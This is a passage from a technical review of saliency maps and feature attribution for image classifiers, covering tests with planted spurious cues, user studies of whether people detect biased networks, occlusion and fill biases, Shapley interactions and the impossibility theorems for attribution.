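That recommendation needs qualifying because the tests scored only images on which adding the artefact reversed the prediction, up to 100 per test. This guarantees that the artefact influenced the network, but a developer can select such images only by already knowing the artefact and adding it. The reversed predictions would then reveal the problem without a saliency map.

The rule also complicates the results for networks trained without the artefact, for which Sun and colleagues say a good map should score zero. If the rule also applied to these networks, the artefact changed the prediction on every image scored, and a map that marked it would be right. The steady scores of Guided Backpropagation are therefore weaker evidence of false alarms than they appear, although Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness in the method in a different way.

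### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are sorted by what the person knows and what the image contains.

| Experiment | Cue in the inspected image? | How the map is judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | With and without | Share of attribution in the cue's region | Partial success, best with SHAP and watermarks |
| Adebayo and colleagues, known cue | Yes | Similarity to a mask | Good for tags and stripes, poor for blur |
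| Adebayo and colleagues, unknown cue | No | Similarity to a normal network's map | No reliable warning |
| Clark and colleagues | With and without | Attribution to the watermark under different training | Little sign of what the network learned |
| Cardozo and colleagues | With and without | Classifier trained on labelled maps | Maps differ, often invisibly |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, and it reverses the prediction | Share of the cue's pixels in the top 10% | Good for SHAP and Attri-Net |

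Sun and colleagues got good results under the most favourable conditions, where the cue was visible, present in the image, and proven to affect the model's output for that image. Adebayo and colleagues also got fairly good results when the image contained a visible cue. Their negative verdict comes mainly from tests on images without the cue, tests with blur as the cue, and normal networks whose saliency maps marked the tag anyway.

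The experiments also tested different saliency methods. Adebayo and colleagues tested only methods based on gradients or a modified backward pass, and Sun and colleagues found that gradient-based methods also did poorly. SHAP performed best in two of the experiments, but it was not computed the same way in all of them. Zhou and colleagues estimated SHAP values from gradients, as Clark and colleagues did when they found that attribution followed brightness. Sun and colleagues used a version that hides regions of the image. Their success with it therefore does not refute the false alarms that Clark and colleagues found, and none of these experiments tested the region-based version against a balanced watermark.

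### Looking for the cue in the training images

A saliency map of a test image can reveal little about a cue that the image doesn't contain. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) instead look for the cue in the training images, where it must be present if the network learned it.

Their method first finds the training images that matter most for a given prediction. Each image, through the loss $\mathcal{L}$ that measures the network's error on it, has a gradient that gives the direction in which training would push the network's weights $\theta$. If two images push in similar directions, training on one should also improve the prediction for the other. The score for a training image $x$ and a test image $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

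$$G(x,t) = \cos\big( \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(t) \big)$$

The second step computes how this score would change with each pixel of the training image:

$$M(x,t) = \frac{\partial G(x,t)}{\partial x}$$

The result is a saliency map of the training image that is specific to one test image. For example, if a training photograph shows a person and a dog, the map marks the person when the test image is labelled "person" and the dog when the test image is labelled "dog".

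To test the method on a shortcut, Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often misclassified the sheep as cows. In one of these misclassified images, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The training images with the highest scores showed sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square.

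Grad-CAM may have been right to highlight the sheep, since the network may have responded to the animal but had too little evidence without the square. A map could in principle mark the empty corner, as Zhou and colleagues' measure allows, but a viewer who saw bare grass highlighted would have no reason to think of a red square without also seeing the training image.

The sheep is a single example, and the method is based on a gradient map, so the square might stand out merely because it is bright and has sharp edges. Another experiment makes this less likely. As Bacha and George put the square on a larger share of the training images, the network recognised fewer sheep without it, and the square became more important in the maps. The square looked the same throughout, so its appearance alone can't explain the increase. Putting the square on both sheep and cows would be a useful further control.

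They also checked whether the marked pixels affect training, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They kept only the top 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. The network's loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels. The advantage over random pixels was statistically clear when they kept between 10% and 60%.

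Finding influential training images is easier if the test image contains the cue. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) planted a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with a different pattern for each class. Given test images with the pattern, its best method retrieved nearly all the relevant training images, but the cue was again known in advance. Adebayo and colleagues tried a related way of ranking training images and concluded that a person has to start from an image that contains the suspected cue. The sheep experiment is a counterexample, at least for a shortcut strong enough to cause frequent mistakes.

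The method needs access to the training data and the network's weights, and someone still has to recognise the cue. A red square beside a sheep is easy to notice, but if the cue were a slight blur, the most influential training images might look like ordinary photographs of sheep.

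## What people conclude from saliency maps

A saliency map exposes a spurious cue only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it, and scores of map quality poorly predict whether viewers will. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people who saw maps with people who did not. Of these 47, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found that maps made people perform worse. The shares overlap because one study can report several results. Benefits were most consistent when people had to find a bias or bug in a network. This is encouraging for detecting spurious cues, but some of the studies behind the finding are less encouraging when read closely.

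### Predicting what a network will do

If people understand a network, they should be able to predict its output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict the output of a VGG16 network that labelled objects in photographs. For each of 14 test photographs, participants predicted whether the network would report a particular animal, which was a cat in one half of the test and a horse in the other.

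To help them, the participants were shown 12 similar training photographs with the network's results. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in three. Half of the participants also saw an LRP map for each example. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph.

People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and equals less than one extra correct answer per person over 14 photographs. The network classified ten of the 14 as containing the animal, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, although participants could not have known that.

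Both groups overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67% of the time when it was right on only 43% of the photographs. With maps, people correctly predicted 44% of the missed animals and 49% of the false reports. Judging from the overall averages, people without maps predicted about 30% and 45%, so most of the improvement came from the missed animals. This is odd, because the example maps for missed animals highlighted very little, and Alqaraawi and colleagues considered them nearly useless. They caution that they did not fully balance the order of the tasks, so comparisons between types of error are unreliable.

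### Which attributes people notice

Before each prediction, participants listed two or three features that they thought the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues divided the answers into features that a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, legs, fur and outline, and general attributes, such as colour, background, lighting and blur. The first group made up 83.9% of the answers from participants who saw maps and 54.6% of those from participants who did not. For horses, participants who saw maps named the legs, outline, tail and belly more often than the others did, and the colour and background less often.

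This effect is much larger than the one on predictions. It suggests that a map can steer people away from colour, which it cannot show, towards parts that it can. Alqaraawi and colleagues raise this possibility, but their data do not settle it. They did not measure whether the network relied on legs or on colour, so it is unclear which group was closer to the truth. Participants also had room for only a few features, so someone who listed legs, tail and outline may still have believed that colour mattered.

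People can also misread a map when the two cues a network might rely on are in different parts of the image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a test using photographs with printed captions. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged whether the pictured object or the caption mattered more to the network. Other tests had indicated that the object mattered much more in every case. People were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right. For photographs of cabs, the maps from one network led people to think the caption mattered more.

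The maps are probably partly to blame, because printed letters, like the watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiments, can stand out whatever the network has learned. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports a similar test with a prompted AI model instead of human readers. The model chose correctly from 72% of Grad-CAM maps and 66% of Integrated Gradients maps, so the maps contained some of the relevant information. It chose correctly 98% of the time with the paper's proposed method, but that method also scores each concept's contribution, which makes the question much easier.

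### Whether people reject a faulty model

A developer may not need to name the cue if the map makes them suspicious enough not to release the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

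With input gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for a network that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. With each method, most people said the faulty network's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the network.

Participants more firmly rejected a network trained on mislabelled images, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but they mostly based this on its predictions rather than on the maps. A wrong breed name is easier to act on than a misplaced highlight. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions in a less familiar field than dog breeds.

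Müller counts this study among the successes because the ratings moved in the right direction. Adebayo and colleagues, however, stress that people did not clearly reject the network. The study compared three kinds of map with one another, so it can't show how people would have rated the same networks without a map.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added that comparison. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Some were told that the network might rely on spurious cues and others were not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores from TCAV, the training images with the most influence on the prediction, or only the predictions. TCAV, a concept-based method, scores how strongly a class depends on a property the user specifies, such as a tag. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale of 1 to 5.

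| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty network. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated it one point lower than people who saw only predictions. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who feels neutral about a network may well release it.

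Surprisingly, the warning made no difference to the SmoothGrad ratings of the faulty network. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a tag can look up the TCAV score for "tag", but with a saliency map they have to decide whether the highlight on the tag is strong enough to matter. The maps of normal networks also highlighted tags.

Ratings of this kind mix up whether people notice a bias with whether they mind it. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. So some participants who gave a 3 may have understood the map correctly.

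In a trial that Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in 2023, clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states diagnosed patients with the help of an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the model's predictions with or without explanations, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not offset that loss.

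The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians followed the models even though the explanations gave them evidence of the bias.

### A plain grid of sorted images

Sixt and colleagues asked people directly which attributes a network used. They compared concept-based explanations and counterfactual images, but not saliency maps, with a much simpler grid of images sorted by the network's output.

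The images showed two kinds of rendered animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is shifted inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. In training images where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. The shape of the blocks, which ranged from cubes to spheres, also correlated with the class, but only when the legs already identified the animal. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

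To find out what the network had learned, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. They counted the legs, colour and shape as relevant because changing them moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background moved it in either direction.

In one user study, 240 people were each assigned to one of three displays. The results cover 192 of them, excluding those who copied their answers or badly misunderstood the task. Each display used the same number of images. The grid showed 50 images in five columns, ranging from those the network classified as Peekies with very high confidence to those it classified as Stretchies with very high confidence. The counterfactual display redrew each animal several times as its score changed. The concept display showed groups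 of images with highlighted regions. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network's predictions, so random answers would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Display | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
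| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better than the grid. They made the colour bias easier to find, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this as a sign that the background mattered. With the grid, colour was the hardest attribute. Many people reasoned that if colour were relevant, every Peeky would be the same colour. Peekies only tended towards one colour, so these people dismissed colour as a cue.

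People who saw the concept display did worse than guessing on every attribute, and four out of five of them wrongly thought the background was relevant. Sixt and colleagues had expected poor results, because the display explains the network by highlighting regions, and colour and shape belong to the same blocks. One participant noticed that the highlight covered the animal and left out the background, "so it could be because of color, shape or rotation".

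A saliency map would have the same difficulty with these animals. The legs would also be a problem, even though they have their own pixels. What matters is their position relative to the spine, and a map could highlight both without showing how they relate. But the score of 32% is not an estimate of how well people would do with saliency maps, because the concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's output and participants found the display confusing for other reasons, such as highlights that appeared and disappeared from one image to the next.

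A grid of images sorted by the network's score takes very little effort to make and requires no access to the inside of the network. It is therefore a useful minimum standard, since an explanation that does no better than the grid isn't worth the extra complexity. The grid only helps if the attributes vary across the images. If every bird has sky behind it, sorting the images by score won't show whether the network is responding to the bird or the sky.

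### When maps help people learn

The benefit of a map can depend on the task even when the instructions stay the same. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people and six attribution methods. Participants studied examples of a network's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its output for new images. The measure of usefulness compares the two groups:

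$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who learned with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who learned without maps}}$$

A value above 1 means that the maps helped. People had to predict the network's answers on three sets of images. In the first, the network told huskies from wolves and had a background bias. In the second, it correctly told apart two similar kinds of leaf. In the third, it often confused two similar species of fox. Maps helped people with the first two sets, but not with the foxes. Methods that scored well on measures of faithfulness were not reliably more useful to people.

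A saliency map can show that a network uses the snow in an image, or which part of a leaf it uses, and people can apply this to the next image. With the foxes, however, Müller suggests that the maps looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong. Knowing that the network uses the fox's face does not help people predict which species it will output if the answer depends on the details of that face.

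Müller cites a study in which saliency maps helped people recognise that a network relied on an artefact, but were less helpful for recognising that it did not. Interviews with professional developers also showed that some stopped looking for other problems after finding an apparent one in a few images.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies ask people which maps they like, or whether they can tell what a map shows. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared pairs of Grad-CAM maps, one from an ordinary network and one from a network trained with a new method, and preferred the second network's map 70.7% of the time. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether a map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification.

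Two other studies set tasks with right answers, but the tasks were about identifying objects. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people a heatmap and a partly masked image, asked them to name the object, and later had them compare the maps from four methods. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) had 200 people look at photographs with at least two objects and work out which one a map was meant to explain.

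None of these tests measures whether people can find a spurious cue. A map that exposed one might even score worse on the masked-image test, because the mask could leave the snow visible and hide the wolf that people have to name.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, come closer to distinguishing where a network responds from what it responds to. They studied internal features of six vision transformers, using responses from 377 people. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described what it represented. Click scores had a maximum of 100, with 50 indicating chance performance.

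The scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on labelled images. Yet people were most confident when they described DINOv2's features. The caption study had found the same weak link between confidence and accuracy nine years earlier, with a different kind of network. Among the six models, those whose features were easier to locate also had features that were easier to describe. Participants also had nine example images and a synthetic picture of the feature, so this does not show that a map reveals a feature's meaning.

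Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people chose which of two images activated a feature. When the researchers replaced the most informative example images with nearly uninformative ones, people should have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for a ResNet-50, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. A result slightly above 50% in a two-way choice is therefore weak evidence that people understood an explanation.

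Studies with doctors show a similar gap between opinions and results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians generally rated heatmaps well. But in one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. When the explanations led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

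### Maps, readers or tasks

The fox experiment is the clearest case of the maps themselves failing. If two maps look the same, even a skilled, trained reader can't tell them apart. The same problem arises when colour and shape are features of the same object.

The clinicians and the quality testers had a different problem, since the highlights were visibly in the wrong place. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes the steps a reader has to take to interpret a map. The reader notices the most prominent red region, uses knowledge of heatmaps to work out what the colour means, and combines this with knowledge of the subject, the data and the method. Most of the quality testers evidently noticed that the highlight was misplaced, but they seem to have lacked a sense of how serious that was. Müller also reports that people tend to assume a network is right when its map highlights something informative,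 and that maps can make people agree with the network more without making them more accurate.

Some of the failures are due to the tasks. Predicting a network's output on a new photograph requires people to generalise from a few examples, which is much harder than spotting a highlighted tag. The small gain that Alqaraawi and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about whether maps expose spurious cues. Their participants also had no map of the photograph they were asked about, whereas a developer inspecting a suspicious prediction would usually have one.

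Researchers can separate errors in the maps from errors in reading them by controlling how correct the maps are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes such an experiment with time series. People learned to predict a simulated AI's classifications from heatmaps that overlapped with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. The same design would work with photographs and a planted cue, such as a hospital tag. If people who saw perfect maps still approved a network that relied on the tag, better attribution methods would not prevent that mistake.

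## Why influence is hard to assign to finer units of an image

A saliency map of a robin would be easier to interpret if it came with separate scores for the red of the breast and the texture of the feathers. The Shapley rule can divide credit among any features that can be switched on and off, but colour and texture can't be switched off directly. Someone has to decide what counts as one feature and then find an edit that removes it from the photograph, and both decisions affect the scores.

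### Choosing the unit

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) gives three reasons why single pixels make poor units. A pixel means little without its neighbours. Its value changes when the photograph is brightened or its contrast raised, even though the picture still shows the same dog. It is also far removed from an idea such as "Labrador". The article instead applies gradient times input to the numbers inside a hidden layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, which gives each number a score. These numbers form a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for the detector, or channel, such as one that responds to floppy ears.

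The cube holds tens of thousands of numbers, so someone has to add them up before a person can read them. Adding over the detectors gives a score for each position, as in an ordinary saliency map. Adding over the positions gives a score for each detector. An invented example with two positions and two detectors shows what gets lost:

| | Floppy-ear detector | Fur detector | Total for position |
|---|---|---|---|
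| Head | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Back | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total for detector | 4 | 2 | |

The head and the back matter equally when the contributions are summed by position, and floppy ears matter twice as much as fur when they are summed by detector. Neither set of totals shows that the fur on the head counted against the class, and the two sets together don't determine the four contributions. Every total would be the same if the ear detector had contributed 1 at the head and 3 on the back, and the fur detector 2 at the head and 0 on the back. In that case, most of the ear detector's contribution would come from the dog's back.

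An algorithm can instead look for groups of positions and detectors that respond together. These groups are easier to read, but each image needs its own, and the researcher has to choose whether they should best reproduce the activations, the gradients or the attributions. Any grouping loses information, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges.

Splitting one unit in two can also change the scores of the others. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if it detects both the beak and the wing of a bird, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley rule gives each part 1/2. If the wing is then split into two halves, and the classifier requires both, each of the three units gets 1/3. The beak's score has fallen even though the classifier and the photograph are the same. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) derives the general rule that an effect requiring all $n$ units of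 a group adds $1/n$ of its size to each unit's Shapley value. Texture could count as one unit or as several (stripes, gloss, grain), and the score for colour would depend on that choice.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, divided biological images into regions with four different algorithms and found that the regions LIME marked as relevant varied strongly depending on the algorithm. They compared the results with areas that a person had marked, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

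In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that they would know which pixels mattered. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and predicts the most common colour. They graded attribution maps from 0 to 1 on how much of the attribution fell on the pixels that mattered and how many of those pixels it covered. LIME's score on this network varied with how the image was segmented. It was below 0.5 with one segmentation algorithm, between 0.5 and 0.6 with another, and above 0.6 with the segmentation model SAM, although flat patches of colour probably suit SAM unusually well.

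In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separated the choice of units from the formula that turns outputs into scores. They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. To grade a map, they covered the image in steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and took the difference between the two runs' average probabilities for the original class. The table gives this difference in percentage points. The per-pixel versions blend the scores of neighbouring regions.

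| Units | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Square grid, one score per pixel | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Regions that follow colour, one score per region | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Regions that follow colour, one score per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Changing the units moved the result by about 3 to 4 points, compared with at most 1.4 points for changing the formula. So if a study finds that SHAP performs better than LIME, the reason may be only that its version of SHAP used better regions.

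### Removing a property from a photograph

Regions at least have borders. To score texture in the way that occlusion scores a region, a researcher would compare the original image $x$ with a copy $x'$ that has no texture:

$$R_{\text{texture}} = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

This drop measures the influence of texture only if the copy differs from the original in texture alone and the network processes the copy as it would a normal photograph. Burgert and colleagues measured how far common edits fall short of the first condition on 800 ImageNet images. The table shows the share of the original's fine variation and edge structure that survived each edit.

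| Edit | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-preserving filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid of pieces | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The box blur removed about four fifths of the texture but also nearly two thirds of the shape, so either loss could explain a drop in accuracy. Burgert and colleagues think the properties can't be completely isolated because they depend on one another. Converting a photograph to greyscale removes all its colour, but it can also remove shape. If a red berry and the green leaf behind it are equally bright, the conversion erases the berry's outline.

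The second condition is harder to check, and most of the evidence concerns regions that researchers have covered or replaced. Black squares remove what they cover but add a new pattern. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the squares covered the least relevant parts first. With a quarter of the image covered, they were largely unrelated to the subject.

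This bias carries over to saliency maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for the ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, and the top-ranked regions agreed little better across colours than random ones would. They then blacked out the top-ranked regions to test which maps had found the important evidence. The network's predictions changed at about the same rate whether the regions came from its own map, a vision transformer's map or a random map.

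Training on images with half of the patches missing reduced the problem, but like adversarial training, it produces a different network from the one being inspected. Leaving tokens out of a vision transformer avoids the problem, but each token represents a whole patch, so this method cannot remove a patch's colour alone.

Using black as the neutral value is an assumption about what "missing" means. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) makes the same point about baselines in general. In the images that Zhang and colleagues made for their hand-built network, the background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each channel). Integrated Gradients and occlusion scored above 0.5 with that grey as the baseline and below 0.5 with pure black, though most people would barely see the difference between the two colours.

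According to *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), filling each region of an image with its own average colour hides less from a classifier than filling every region with the same colour, and it hides even less when the regions are small. Many small patches of average colour amount to a low-resolution copy of the photograph. Such a fill could help test whether a classifier relies on texture, but it can't test for colour because it keeps each region's average colour.

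Blurring has a similar limitation. *IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, notes that blurring obscures information without eliminating it. A blurred slide, for example, still has the colour of its stain. The study also describes filling a region with pixel values drawn at random from the image. This avoids a large block of one colour and destroys the arrangement of the pixels, but it keeps the overall mix of colours and introduces a new, speckled texture.

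Inpainting replaces a region with content that fits its surroundings. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared it with simpler fills by replacing random regions and recording the probability that the network still assigned to the original class. They interpret a high average probability to mean that the network can still use the rest of the image. A diffusion model, which generates realistic image content, scored highest but needed much more computation. Pieces of other training photographs scored poorly because, though real, they conflicted with the rest of the picture.

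How strange an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how it will affect a model. Large patches of plain colour hardly affected a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, but they disrupted one trained with the standard recipe.

A high classifier score after a patch is replaced may also mean that the fill restored the evidence. If a diffusion model fills a hole in a snowfield with more snow, the patch's measured influence will be about zero, however much the classifier relies on snow. Inpainting produces the most natural images, but it can therefore hide a background cue. A black square removes the snow, but the classifier may respond to the square itself.

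Tests of saliency methods depend on the same choices. Blücher and colleagues ranked several attribution methods under 40 combinations of fill, region size and network. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important regions first and 23 when they removed the least important first. In one comparison, Integrated Gradients ranked first when the removed regions were filled with pieces of training photographs and last when they were filled using diffusion. Combining the two orders of removal, as Pihlgren and Främling later did, reduced the number of rankings to seven. On that combined measure, Shapley values scored 0.40 even with their worst fill, ahead of LRP at 0.35 and Integrated Gradients at 0.23, so some comparisons can still be useful with a poor fill.

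Zhang and colleagues built a second version of their network, which responds erratically to colours outside its design, to see how far unfamiliar images can distort such tests. When a test gradually deleted pixels, its ranking of the methods had a correlation with the true ranking of 0.61 for the orderly version and 0.47 for the erratic one. For a test that adds pixels back, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02. The size of the drop depends on how erratic they made the network, and nobody knows the true ranking for a trained network.

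### When two cues interact

Suppose that someone could switch the colour and the texture of a robin off cleanly. Let the classifier's output be 0 with neither cue, 1 with both, and $t$ with either one alone. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value of colour:

$$\phi_{\text{colour}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(t - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - t) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The value of $t$ cancels out, and the same calculation gives texture 1/2. Three quite different classifiers therefore get identical scores:

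| | Either cue is enough | Each cue adds half | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both cues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one cue | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each cue | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drop when one cue disappears | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

A developer can't tell from a score of 1/2 for colour whether painting the robin's breast brown would leave the prediction unchanged or destroy it. Two classifiers can have the same saliency map because colour and texture occupy the same pixels, but here the classifiers' scores are the same even though colour and texture are scored separately.

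Removing one cue at a time distinguishes the three classifiers, but it can still mislead when either cue is enough. Removing just one then leaves the output at 1, so colour and texture each score zero even though the classifier depends only on them. This could easily happen with a spurious cue. If nearly every robin in the training set has both a red breast and a certain feather texture, the network may learn to accept either. A test that removes only the colour would then show that colour has no influence, even though the network would still call a red toy a robin.

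Burgert and colleagues came closer to testing whether one cue is enough by suppressing two properties at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour. However, the edits left traces of the suppressed properties, so no property was completely isolated.

Another solution is to report the interaction as a separate number:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{colour}) - v(\text{texture}) + v(\text{neither}) = 1 - 2t$$

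where $v$ is the output with the named cues present. The result is −1 when either cue is enough, 0 when each adds half, and 1 when both are needed. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes an extension called n-Shapley values, which adds such terms for groups of up to $n$ features, because individual Shapley values cannot reveal these relationships.

The number of possible interactions between regions grows quickly. An image with 50 regions has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, although *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* cites evidence that only a few interactions matter in most networks. Researchers also disagree about how to divide the effects of larger groups of features. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) describes one scheme in which pairs receive part of an effect that occurs only when three features are all present.

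An interaction of zero is also ambiguous. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) interprets an interaction as synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. If either cue is enough in half of the images and both are needed in the other half, the average interaction is zero, as it would be if the cues never interacted. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes a similar distinction for correlated features. The Shapley rule splits both kinds of interaction equally among the features involved.

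### The impossibility theorems

Attribution scores can be uninformative even when features don't interact. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

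The theorems also require a class of models rich enough that a model can behave one way near the image in question and another way farther away. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this requirement. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does.

A model with one pixel is enough to illustrate the problem. The pixel's brightness is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the model's output follows straight lines between the values in the table. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0.

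| Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Score | Effect of slight brightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Output rises |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output falls |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Output rises |

A score of 1 is compatible with all three responses, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that the model ignores the pixel. The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature, and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution scores. If the sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly recognises each response, in the worst case over all models in the class, then

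$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Saliency scores provide no better guarantee than a coin toss of distinguishing certain pairs of network responses, such as whether the output changes or stays the same when a watermark's pixels change. A coin toss identifies each response correctly with probability 0.5. A user therefore needs to know more about the network before concluding from a high score that it is sensitive to a watermark, or from a low score that it is not.

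The worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance. For a simple family of curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time for certain baselines. They then trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to chance at identifying the pixels that affected the output most, although the last three sometimes did much better on tabular data.

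The image experiment is weaker evidence about watermarks than the theorem's example suggests. People use a saliency map to judge regions rather than single pixels, and the version of SHAP in the experiment covered pixels in groups.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature. To detect a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$, a test with $n$ random queries has perfect specificity and

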